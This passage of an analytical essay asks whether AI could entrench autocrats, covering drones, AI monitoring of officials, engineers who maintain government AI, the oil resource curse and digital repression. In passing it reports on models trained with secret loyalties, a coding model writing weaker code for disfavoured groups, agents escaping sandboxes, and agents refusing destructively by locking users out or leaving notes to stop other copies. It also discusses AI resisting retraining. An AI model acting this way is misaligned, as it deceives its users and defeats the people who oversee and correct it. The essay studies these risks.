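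Drones would also give a ruler only crude control, because they can watch and kill but can't search a flat, handcuff someone or guard a prison. A ruler with many drones and few reliable police would more often have to choose between tolerating a protest and massacring the protesters. Robots that could make arrests would change this, but building them would take much more technical progress.

Governments agreed to write rules for autonomous weapons at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also opposed binding rules.

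Even a binding text might not apply to a ruler who used such weapons on protesters. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers armed conflicts and, since a 2001 amendment, explicitly excludes riots and similar disturbances. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar gap. It forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it at home. Human rights law does cover policing, but it did not prevent the crackdown by Iran's forces in January.

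### How far the record supports Amodei

Amodei assumes that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. The uprisings strongly support the first claim. In Tunisia, Egypt, Bangladesh, Nepal and Syria, leaders fell within two weeks of losing the support of their armed forces, and their power to cut off the internet or read messages didn't save them. Iran's government kept the support of its forces and survived the country's largest protests since 1979.

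The second half has much weaker support. Conscience probably influenced some junior officers in Bangladesh, and there are isolated accounts of Iranian soldiers who refused to fire. But the Egyptian generals were protecting their position, and the Syrian conscripts were saving themselves. Police in Tunisia, Egypt and Bangladesh killed hundreds of people before the armies held back. In Iran, any limit set by human decency was too high to stop the security forces from killing several thousand people.

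Amodei's more modest claim is that professionally trained people are more likely than drones to refuse unlawful orders. This fits Egypt and Tunisia in 2011, though other factors besides professionalism also restrained their armies. Margulies's comparison of conscripts and volunteers doesn't test the claim, because volunteers may be badly trained and conscripts may serve under professional officers.

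Automation would remove both the scruples and the self-interest that lead soldiers and police to refuse orders, so Mubarak and Hasina might have stayed in power if they had commanded an obedient automated force. Such a force would have made less difference in Iran, where soldiers and police obeyed the government. Automation is therefore most dangerous in countries whose armies would otherwise refuse orders, which probably include most democracies.

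All of these cases are uprisings that grew large enough to test whether the armed forces would obey, so they don't show how often soldiers refuse orders in general. They also leave out the orders that rulers never gave because they expected soldiers to refuse. Nobody can count those orders, but a ruler with obedient machines could give them without risking refusal.

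## Officials, engineers and the loyalty of AI staff

Most people who work for a ruler are unarmed, but tax officials, censors, intelligence analysts and ministers can delay or leak orders, steal from the state, or help a rival who has soldiers. A ruler with an automated army would still have to worry about these officials.

In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) sets out an argument he made with the security expert Bruce Schneier in *Foreign Affairs*. They think AI offers autocrats two ways to deal with unreliable subordinates. A ruler can use AI to watch them so closely that they dare not shirk or conspire, or he can give their work to machines. Gunitsky calls this "agency alignment" via monitoring and via substitution. If either worked well, it would ease the trade-off between loyalty and competence, because a ruler could employ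 able people without fearing them, or do without them.

### Zero Trust and the officials who switched it off

The best-documented attempt to monitor officials with AI is a Chinese anti-corruption system that its researchers called Zero Trust. The Chinese Academy of Sciences built it with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. According to Chen's South China Morning Post article, *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, the system could compare records from more than 150 protected government databases and map an official's relatives and friends. If an official's savings jumped, or a cousin bid for a government contract, the software estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities when the estimate passed a set threshold. It could also check satellite images to see whether a village had received the road the government had paid for.

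After 2012, Zero Trust caught 8,721 government employees in misconduct such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. The experiment covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country, and most were poor and remote. One of the researchers told Chen that the experiment was limited in this way to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats.

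Bureaucrats resisted anyway. A disciplinary official in Jiangxi province said that nobody in government wanted to supply the data, though people usually complied under a little pressure. Others pointed out that no law authorized a computer to read sensitive databases. Several local governments in Hunan province, including Mayang county, shut the system down. By 2019 the researchers had little or no hope of extending it nationwide.

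Gunitsky thinks Zero Trust probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. That may be right, but the numbers don't show that it was unusually effective. By Chen's account, China had disciplined more than 1.4 million party members and government employees since 2012. At the national average, the test areas would have accounted for 1 percent of those cases, or 14,000, which is more than Zero Trust produced. The comparison is rough, because remote counties may employ fewer officials and some may have used the system for only part of the period. The software also couldn't explain its conclusions, so investigators had to check each case themselves, and a county might have dropped it for that reason alone. Most of the evidence that frightened officials sabotaged the system comes from anonymous researchers who had worked on it, though an official in Ningxiang who was still using it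 said publicly that his agency was "under enormous pressure".

Local officials could defeat Zero Trust because they held the data it needed and could switch it off. Better AI would not have changed this. A ruler could change it by moving the databases to the capital, though his own bureaucracy might resist for a long time.

China's leaders retreated from the idea in 2019 but have since returned to it in a narrower form. In January 2025, Xi Jinping called for new anti-corruption tools, and guidelines followed on using AI to check bids for public contracts, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. The same month, investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, who managed state-owned assets, after software flagged several tenders. They found that he had taken bribes from bidders to pay off the committees that reviewed their bids. A local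 official said there were too many tenders for people to check each one. China punished 983,000 people for corruption in 2025, as The Nation Thailand's *China punishes 69 senior officials in 2025 graft crackdown* (2026) reports, so a few publicised cases can't show how much AI contributed.

### Finding disloyal officials

Civil servants can resist abuses of power by working slowly, leaking information or refusing to cooperate, because politicians can't fully observe what they do or believe. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that AI is closing this gap by merging records that used to sit in separate systems, which lets illiberal leaders find and punish disloyal staff on a large scale. She wants democracies to update the laws that protect civil servants in response.

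Resistance by officials has mattered in the United States. According to Lawfare, a career civil servant's disclosure drew attention to the first Trump administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, which led to the president's impeachment. Software that logged who had opened which document, and compared the log with phone records, might have identified the civil servant early. Officials who resist by working slowly are harder to punish. Software can easily find an official who takes twice as long as her colleagues over deportation orders, but she may just be careful. If a group of officials all slow down together, none of them will stand out from the others.

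Monitoring insiders avoids much of the false-alarm problem that Anastasopoulos and Lian described in searches of a whole population. Suppose ten of a ruler's 1,000 insiders are plotting against him. A test that correctly classifies 99 percent of plotters and 99 percent of loyal insiders would probably flag all ten plotters and about ten of the 990 others. About half of those flagged would be plotters, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in their example of a city of a million. The ruler could also have everyone flagged followed, since there would be only about 20 of them.

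But a test of loyalty is unlikely to be that accurate. There are few failed plots to learn from, and senior insiders know roughly how the surveillance works because some of them run it. Mistakes about insiders are also more dangerous for the ruler. A shopkeeper can do little about an undeserved warning, but a general who sees a loyal colleague arrested may move against the ruler before he is arrested himself.

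A ruler might therefore prefer to collect evidence against officials without using it. Burma's generals kept incriminating files on one another, and most of the officials Zero Trust caught stayed in their posts. An official who knows the ruler could imprison him at any time has a strong reason to obey. If AI could compile such a file on every insider, the ruler could tolerate corruption as a form of payment and still threaten to punish insiders for it. If insiders could no longer meet without his knowledge, that would also weaken their ability to threaten him together, which Svolik thinks is the only protection a dictator's allies have.

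### Plans to automate government

Several governments have announced the more ambitious project of replacing officials with AI. In April 2025, Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, told a forum in Moscow that AI could certainly replace half of the country's officials and possibly more, according to RT's *AI can replace half of Russia’s civil servants*. He made an exception for doctors and teachers. Gunitsky reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates promised in 2026 to hand half of the federal government's work to AI agents within two years.

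The results so far are modest. Russia set up a government centre for AI development in June 2025. Interfax's *Half of business processes in Russian construction, housing, communal services* (2026) quotes a deputy minister who wants AI tools to support half of the processes in those fields by 2030, and officials have set targets for regions and federal bodies. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko chose Tatarstan to show what AI was already doing for regional governments. According to digital.tatarstan.ru's *Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko emphasizes the experience of implementing AI* (2025), software that monitors the streets there has helped workers clear snow 50 percent faster and finds road defects in an hour instead of two days. This service is useful, but it probably has very little effect on how much the ruler depends on anyone. The Emirati deadline is in 2028, so it is too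 early to judge that plan.

Replacing half of the officials is also a misleading measure, because the people who overthrow rulers are mostly generals, security chiefs and senior party figures, and a government could replace every clerk in the country without removing one of them. Clerks matter because an unpopular order may need thousands of them to carry it out. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) treat the automation of discretionary decisions within government agencies as one way very advanced AI could push a free society towards despotism. If software decides whether a family qualifies for housing and an official only passes on the decision, the official can no longer be lenient.

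Propaganda is further along in replacing staff with AI. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters are AI-generated, and was pleased that they need no salary and can't get arrested. Gunitsky adds that they won't interrupt the news with an anti-war sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did on Russian television shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. RT still needs people to decide what the AI presenters say.

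Some rulers may want to keep human officials even if machines could do the work. Kazakhstan's first vice minister for AI, Rostislav Konyashkin, cited responsibility as the reason his country is not considering "digital" vice ministers, according to Kupbayeva in *We are accountable, they are not*. Political officials answer personally for their decisions, which software can't do. A ruler also has a selfish reason to keep officials who can be held responsible. When bread prices rise, he can dismiss the minister of agriculture, but if he has boasted that AI runs the ministry, the public will have only him to blame.

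A ruler could get much of the benefit of an automated government without replacing any top officials. A loyal but incompetent minister with an excellent AI adviser might run the economy about as well as an able minister who could threaten the ruler. This would weaken the trade-off between loyalty and competence sooner and more cheaply than fully automating the government. But the loyal minister couldn't tell when the advice was wrong, or when somebody had tampered with it.

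### The engineers as a new palace guard

Gunitsky and Schneier's central objection to replacing officials with AI is the risk of tampering. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and this work is too technical for the ruler to judge. He has therefore exchanged many unreliable officials for a small group of engineers who are harder to check. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' guard, which later auctioned the throne.

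Engineers have power because they decide what the ruler sees, including which threats the software reports and how prominently. In June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched his men towards Moscow, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services for news of the mutiny. Gunitsky imagines a future ruler who gets such news through software that sorts intercepted messages and camera footage. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours without anyone in the palace knowing why.

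It is plausible, though hypothetical, that engineers could help overthrow a ruler by disabling his surveillance systems. This alone would not replace him, so they would also need an ally who commands armed men, as Yevgeny Prigozhin did when he led the Wagner mutiny in 2023. Finding one would expose them to the ordinary risks of a conspiracy. They would not need such an ally if the army were automated and the same engineers maintained it.

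Gunitsky's evidence that regimes already feel this dependence comes from Russia. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their companies from taxes. When Putin ordered a mobilisation seven months later, IT workers received full exemptions. Gunitsky argues that the privileges were this broad because a regime can't know in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep them all. But Russia's banks, phone networks and arms factories also need programmers, and the government would have had to keep them even if it had no plans to automate anything. The exemptions show that skilled people can bargain with an autocrat in wartime, but not that he fears a coup by them.

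Rulers have long guarded against disloyal troops by keeping two forces and setting them against each other. Suppose a ruler does the same with two teams of engineers, each with an independent 10 percent chance of betraying him. If every change to the system needs both teams' approval, a hidden change requires both to be disloyal, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If each team can change the system by itself, the chance that at least one will sabotage it is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, which is worse than with a single team. The arrangement also needs twice as many engineers, and few autocracies have enough for one team. It therefore depends both on recruitment and on strict access rules, which someone with technical skills has to enforce.

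### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI systems, so the staff who run the AI they depend on will work for foreign companies. The Emirates' flagship project is a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Gunitsky points out that the US government will partly control the infrastructure behind the country's plans. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models under an export-control order. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

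A ministry that had dismissed its staff and relied on one of those models would have had to stop work or switch to a weaker model. The episode was short and covered only two models, and a government can prepare for another by keeping a second supplier. Still, the episode is better evidence of dependence than the Russian exemptions, because the supplier's government cut off access.

Foreign guards can also suit a ruler, because they have no local following and can't easily take the throne. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars to a company belonging to Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater, to raise a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. An American AI company in the Gulf is in much the same position. It could cripple the government, but its managers are unlikely to want to rule Abu Dhabi.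 They, or the US government, are more likely to want concessions.

An AI company's leaders do have a following and political interests in the country where the company is based. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that AI agents could give a handful of firms unprecedented leverage over democratic states, and could help would-be autocrats with surveillance and "autocratic legalism", the use of law to dismantle checks on their power. An elected leader who automates the civil service with one company's models may come to need the company's consent instead of that of officials.

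A government can escape the threat of a cut-off by downloading an open model, but it then has to trust software that someone else trained. *Schneier on Security* quotes a study of the Chinese coding model Qwen3-Coder by Hirundo, a company that offers a modified version of the model. When a request mentioned an American defence contractor instead of a Chinese one, the model was 19 percent more likely to produce a program that attackers could break into. Programs for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read other people's secrets. Asking for secure code didn't solve the problem. The gaps disappeared after Hirundo altered the model to remove what the company called alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

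Hirundo has a commercial interest in this result, and Schneier wanted more details about how the company removed the bias. The result doesn't show that anyone created the bias on purpose, since a model trained to treat certain groups as hostile might write worse code for them as a side effect. Buyers should still worry, because the model did the work for every customer but did it slightly worse for some, who would have had trouble noticing.

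An engineer or supplier could try to give a government's AI a secret loyalty by deliberately training it to serve him covertly. For a digital praetorian, this would be safer than delaying alerts by hand, since the AI could act for him when he was nowhere near the system. This possibility gives a ruler good reason to automate his government slowly. But a secret loyalty would not restore the protection that human officials give the public, because the power would belong to whoever had trained the model.

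### Could AI replace the engineers too?

Writers who worry about concentration of power could reply to Gunitsky and Schneier that if AI can do the work of officials and soldiers, it can presumably do the work of engineers too, so rulers would no longer depend on engineers' loyalty either. Gunitsky limits his claim to "the foreseeable future" and mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that the systems would soon run themselves.

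AI companies are a good place to test this because they have the best models and strong reasons to automate their own work. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, so a ruler in 2026 already needs fewer programmers than Gunitsky and Schneier suggest. But the companies still rely on people. Steckler, who is otherwise sceptical about AI takeovers, is seriously concerned about agents escaping their isolated environments, hacking companies and probing government websites. Someone has to notice when this happens and decide how to respond. An autocracy that rents last year's models and has few experts would find this harder than the companies do.

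Partial automation could make the problem Gunitsky and Schneier describe worse for a while. If AI did 95 percent of the work of a team of 200 engineers, the ruler would depend on the remaining ten. He could pay them huge salaries and have each of them followed, but each would know much more about the system than a member of the old team did, and replacing one could take months.

AI might also reduce the engineers' main advantage, which is that the ruler can't understand what they do. He could have another model review every change they make and explain it in plain language. A deliberate delay in the alerts would be difficult to hide from a capable model that checked every change. This is a real weakness in the objection, even if AI doesn't replace the engineers. But the ruler must then trust the reviewing model and whoever trained it. He could compare answers from models made in several countries,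 reasonably assuming that American and Chinese developers are unlikely to plot against him together. The models might still share blind spots, and a ruler at war with one of those countries might not be able to use its model.

Once AI did all the engineering, including training its successors, the ruler would no longer depend on human engineers. Ajeya Cotra, whom Steckler quotes, warns that at that stage AI agents could take control of an AI company's operations and the development of future systems without anyone's approval. The ruler would have replaced people who might betray him, but whom he could imprison, with machines whose aims he couldn't verify. Whether this made him safer would depend almost entirely on whether their training had made them loyal.

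### Whose orders should an AI official follow?

Officials who stall their work or leak information decide for themselves that some orders should be resisted. If AI takes their jobs, its developers and buyers will have to decide in advance which orders it should resist, if any. *Law-Following AI* warns that government AI agents may carry out unlawful orders much more readily than people would, unless their developers design them to follow the law.

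Davidson's *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* shows how much such a design would leave undecided. One of his scenarios is fairly easy. An American general who commands a corps of robots tells the AI coordinating them that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government. He orders it to occupy the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam Congress's communications and disperse protesters, which an AI that follows the law should refuse to do.

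Davidson then supposes that the general has a memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch. The memorandum concludes that the deployment is lawful under the Insurrection Act, a statute on the domestic use of troops. The AI thinks the reasoning is bad, but doesn't know that the head of the office is the general's associate. It may be helping with a coup if it obeys, but refusing would put its own reading of the law above that of a legitimate legal authority.

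If the AI wrongly refuses the order, the general can go to Congress or a court and the deployment happens a day late, but if it wrongly obeys, there may soon be no independent court to complain to. The second mistake is worse, which favours refusal when an order would put troops around the legislature, though in a real insurrection a day's delay could also be disastrous. A reader of Davidson's summary raised the practical difficulty that a model can pass every ordinary test and still fail when the authority it has learned to trust is deceiving it. Developers can simulate corrupt lawyers, but the model may detect the simulation.

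Davidson's hardest case is entirely legal. Robots do all the fighting in a future American military, but thousands of officers each command a different part of it, so nobody can direct the whole force without their cooperation. An AI receives a lawful, verified order to connect the whole force to a single terminal. Anyone at that terminal, whether the rightful commander or a thief, would control the entire military. The law permits this because lawmakers never imagined that one person could give orders to an army without anyone in between.

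Davidson offers no solution. The case for refusing to build that terminal is strong, since the country would lose little by waiting for Congress to consider it, and could hardly undo it after someone had misused it. Turning this into a general rule is much harder. Ministers merge departments and appoint single commanders all the time, and an AI that treated every such order as a power grab would make government impossible. An AI with a high threshold for refusing might miss a patient leader who asked for the terminal in 50 small steps that each looked like routine maintenance. Svolik's established autocrats overcame their allies in much the same way.

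A rule against concentrating power also gives power to whoever writes it. If an AI company trains its models to refuse certain lawful orders, it gains a veto over an elected government without having been elected itself. The company might use the veto well, but citizens who dislike a government policy would soon ask it to block that policy too. In a democracy, publishing the rules and having the legislature approve them would answer part of this objection. In an autocracy, the ruler controls the legislature, and a foreign developer's veto may be one of the few checks left.

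How an AI refuses also matters. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) collects cases in which AI agents went beyond declining a task, such as by locking a person out of his own system or writing notes to stop other copies of the model from finishing the task. hadad thinks an agent should stop, say that it has stopped, and leave any further action to its provider. This distinction would matter greatly for a military AI. An army can protect the constitution by declining to surround parliament, but if it locks out its commander it has mutinied, and the next mutiny might be for worse reasons.

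Training for very firm refusals may itself produce such behaviour. simeon_c (2026), whose cofounder was the person locked out, blames the safety training in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that*. He thinks models that must withstand endless attempts to trick them become paranoid about anything resembling the forbidden activity. One incident is weak evidence for a general trade-off, but the worry applies directly to AI officials, because people would try very hard to talk them into helping with a coup.

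An AI that only refuses and says so is easier to accept, but a ruler can also replace it more easily. When officials resigned instead of dismissing the Watergate prosecutor in 1973, Nixon had to search publicly for someone who would do it. A ruler whose AI refuses can order engineers to retrain it overnight. An AI that accepts retraining will keep refusing only as long as the engineers refuse to retrain it, but if it resists, no human can correct it when its judgement is wrong. Davidson also lists this conflict among his hard cases for that reason. One possible safeguard is to prevent any single person from ordering the retraining, so that a president would need the agreement of, say, a court and a legislative committee before anyone could change what the AI refuses to do.

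## Rulers' economic dependence on their citizens

Autocrats depend on their citizens' work, even though most citizens never carry out orders for them. Citizens grow the food, run the power stations and pay the taxes that fund the army. If this dependence gives rulers a reason to treat people well or share power with them, AI that did the work could remove that reason, even if nobody planned a coup.

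### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who holds power, by voting or threatening to revolt. A state that taxes its workers earns more if they are healthy and educated, so it builds schools, roads and courts. Once AI does the work more cheaply, a school no longer pays for itself, and the government would have no financial reason to fund human teachers even if parents still wanted them.

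Drago and Laine compare states in this future to rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if rich countries came to depend that heavily on taxes from AI companies.

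*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument, covering culture and the economy as well as the state. It argues that people influence these systems partly on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because the systems can't run without them. On this view, states extended schooling and political rights because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Competition would push governments and companies to replace these people with AI even if nobody wanted the overall result.

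The two accounts differ over who ends up with power. Drago and Laine expect the people who control the AI companies, the state, land and energy to hold it, at least for a while. This is close to the concentration-of-power threat model. Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass to AI systems that no human really directs, in which case the officials nominally in charge would lose influence too.

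Drago and Laine hope that strong democratic institutions could share out the income from AI, as Norway shares its oil wealth, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution would make people dependent on a state that no longer relied on them.

Both accounts depend on AI improving until it can do nearly all human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted progress as a common assumption of such gradual scenarios. If progress stopped early enough, workers could instead end up with more bargaining power than they have now. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only as full automation approaches.

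Rulers' economic dependence on their citizens has also not always given those citizens freedom or political power. A ruler who needs people's work can force them to do it. Russian landowners depended on their serfs' labor, and the law bound the serfs to the land until 1861. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed after about two generations. China has also educated its workers but remains an autocracy.

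Surveillance states can't show how much a government is restrained by needing its workers, because every one of them so far has needed them. The Chinese government taxes the people it watches, and there is no similar government that could do without its people to compare it with. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the influence people have through their work is hard to recognise because "we have never seen its absence". Existing surveillance states do show that needing workers doesn't prevent a government from building a harsh system of digital control.

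### What internet shutdowns cost

Internet shutdowns are the closest digital test of whether economic dependence on citizens restrains rulers, because the government stops people from working in order to control them. If rulers cared enough about the lost output, shutdowns should be rare or short.

Most estimates of the loss come from a simple formula, which Voidly's *Cost of an internet shutdown* sets out:

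loss = GDP × digital share of GDP × hours of shutdown / 8,760.

Voidly's formula divides the annual value of a country's digital economy by the 8,760 hours in a year, so a country with a GDP of $300 billion and a digital share of 5 percent would lose about $41 million in a day-long shutdown. Where Voidly has no figure for a country's digital share, it assumes 10 percent, which would double the estimate in this example. The formula leaves out knock-on effects such as cancelled flights. It also treats every hour as equally costly, although companies can usually cope better with a short interruption than a long one.

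Simon Migliano, a researcher at PrivacyCo, used a tool of this kind and told Fox News that Iran's blackout in January 2026 cost an estimated $37.4 million a day and more than $780 million in total. Iran's communications minister estimated the daily cost at 5,000 billion tomans. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) converts this to about $38 million, but ASL19 could not establish how the ministry had calculated it. The minister put the damage to the "core" of the digital economy at only a tenth of that amount, so about nine-tenths of his estimate consists of effects outside that core.

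The estimates for the second shutdown, which began with the American and Israeli attack on 28 February, are no more reliable. bne IntelliNews' *Iran’s internet curbs cost digital economy $1bn since late February* (2026) quotes Abbas Ashtiani, an industry official, as putting the daily loss at $30–35 million. In Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*, he put it at $10–15 million. Both articles give a total of about $1 billion for a little over seven weeks, or roughly $20 million a day, which is outside both ranges.

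Iran's government kept the country offline despite the economic damage. SBS (2026) reported that the shutdown had become the longest nationwide outage ever recorded. According to Iran International, the communications minister eventually estimated the total cost at about $1.5 billion, less than 1 percent of Iran's annual GDP, and officials said that the restrictions protected the government from cyberattacks. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day* reports that a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce compared the damage to losing several large bridges and power plants every day and complained that "no one seems to care". A government at war may accept losses that it would avoid in peacetime. But the monitoring firm Top10VPN estimated that the worldwide cost of shutdowns also rose by 156 percent in 2025, to $19.7 billion, according to Eco-Business'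 *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026).

Economic losses may have changed how Iran shuts down the internet. The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* describes decades of work on a domestic internet that could reduce these losses. In 2026 this network kept a few basic services running. Internet Policy Review's *The price of access* describes a further move to tiered and paid access, which leaves most people with a poor and expensive connection. Security concerns or the income from selling access could also explain these changes, and nobody has shown that the losses caused them.

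If the losses did cause it, the government responded to its dependence on people's work by making repression cheaper. Advanced AI could lower the cost much further. If AI did most of the online work over connections that the government kept open, disconnecting citizens would cost very little.

### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Oil states offer more evidence, because their rulers have had a large income that took few citizens to produce. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He tested whether a country's reliance on oil exports predicted its democracy score, on a scale of 0 to 10, five years later, allowing for income, religion, its earlier score and other factors. He estimated that relying on oil as much as Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a country's score by 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of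 food and other farm products did not. This fits the rentier theory, because farming employs many people and pays most of its income to them instead of to the state.

Ross also tested possible explanations for this effect. A government with oil can tax its citizens less, and they may then demand less say in how it spends money. When he added taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent, which suggests that taxation explains only a small part of the effect. He quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes had led people in the Middle East to demand accountable government. Oil states also spent more on their armed forces but did not have more soldiers.

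Oil states may be autocratic because of their history rather than their oil, and Ross's method did not fully rule this out. In a footnote, he reports that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for permanent differences between countries. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) tested this objection with data going back to 1800. They followed countries as their resource income rose and fell, and found no sign that more resource income made them less democratic.

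Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran these models on the same data and found that autocracies with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, those without it did so more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments seized the oil industry from foreign companies. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from half in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974. They say they can't prove this explanation without better data on nationalisation.

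They also object that about half of Haber and Menaldo's study covers only countries with resource wealth. Many oil states became slightly more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil changed much more. Looking only at the oil states would therefore miss that oil may have kept them from becoming more democratic.

Scholars still disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, which concluded that it does. He writes that oil's most robust effect is to keep existing autocracies from democratising. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, reply that any such effect is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia were major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships, yet both became democracies. Schmoll and Swenson,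 in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that a general resource curse exists, but they see substantial evidence that oil stabilises autocracies.

Oil therefore probably helps some autocrats stay in power, but perhaps not for the reason that the intelligence curse requires. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) found that oil wealth helps autocrats survive by making rival autocratic groups less likely to overthrow them, and that it increases military spending, which may deter coups. This evidence suggests that oil money helps a ruler against insiders, but it doesn't show that he can ignore everyone else.

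### How AI income would differ from oil income

Oil states still need people, above all soldiers but also oil workers. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's exports and helped to bring down the Shah. A ruler with machines that could do the work of soldiers and oil workers would have less to fear from either group.

A ruler's fear of revolt can also benefit the public. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's entourage kept the money, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. *The Intelligence Curse* cites this comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that credible threats of revolt led most of the Gulf monarchies to build welfare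 states. Drones and better surveillance could remove such threats, and the record of oil states would then understate the risk from AI.

Other differences make AI less useful to a ruler than oil. The work of Andersen and Ross suggests that oil did little for autocrats when foreign companies kept much of the profit, and AI companies might keep much of theirs. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, of which workers earn 60 and companies 40, and the government taxes both at 25 percent. It collects 25 units, including 15 from workers. If AI cuts wages to 10 and raises profits to 90, the government still collects 25, but only 2.5 come from workers, so it hardly needs them as taxpayers. But if the companies can move half of their profits abroad, the government collects only 13.75 and loses almost half of its revenue.

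An autocracy that rents AI from a foreign company can't nationalise it as easily as an oil field, because the chips, the engineers and the model may all be in another country. Competition could also hold down profits from AI, because several companies may offer similar models, whereas rivals can't copy an oil field. Drago and Laine reply that AI, unlike oil, won't run out, so a government would have no long-term reason to develop other industries. Cheap AI could also weaken workers without giving the ruler any new revenue, because the ruler and employers could buy AI labour instead of hiring people.

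The evidence from oil is fairly reassuring for established democracies. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that had an oil shock with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. In most cases, oil made the country less democratic in the long run, but it did not harm democracy in countries that were already highly democratic. The usual example is Norway, whose oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. However, about 70 percent of its government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, so Norway does not show how a democracy would treat citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needed.

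## Whether digital repression makes regimes last longer

Scholars still disagree about whether oil keeps autocrats in power, even though their data go back to 1800. Data on digital repression go back only to about 2000. They are also harder to interpret, because a ruler decides how much to repress but not how much oil lies under the country.

The concentration-of-power threat model is about entrenchment. Face recognition seems to have reduced protest in some Chinese prefectures, but a tool can do that without entrenching the regime, because most protests never endanger a regime and many rulers fall for other reasons. To measure entrenchment, researchers have to compare whole regimes over many years.

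### Autocracies from 2001 to 2017

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, made this comparison with ratings by country experts. They built an index of digital repression from six ratings, which cover how far a government censors, monitors and shuts down social media, how far it filters and shuts down the internet, and whether it runs its own social media platforms. A separate index measures what the government is technically able to do. Eritrea and Tajikistan repressed more than their technical ability would suggest, which was possible because almost any government can switch off the internet. None of the six ratings measures AI directly, so the comparison is mostly evidence about older tools.

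When a regime's digital repression score rose by one unit, a little more than a standard deviation, its chance of facing at least one protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58 percent. In a similar analysis, the number of protests fell by 6 to 10 percent. The researchers compared each year's protests with the previous year's repression because the experts' ratings can reflect events later in the same year. Tunisia's score, for example, fell sharply in 2011 after protesters overthrew Ben Ali. Comparing protests and repression in the same year could have made a regime's fall look like a result of low repression.

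They illustrate the finding with Cambodia, where the government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés and set up a "Cyber War Team" after a disputed election in 2013. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used brute force against the protesters, so it's unclear how much of the drop was due to the digital measures.

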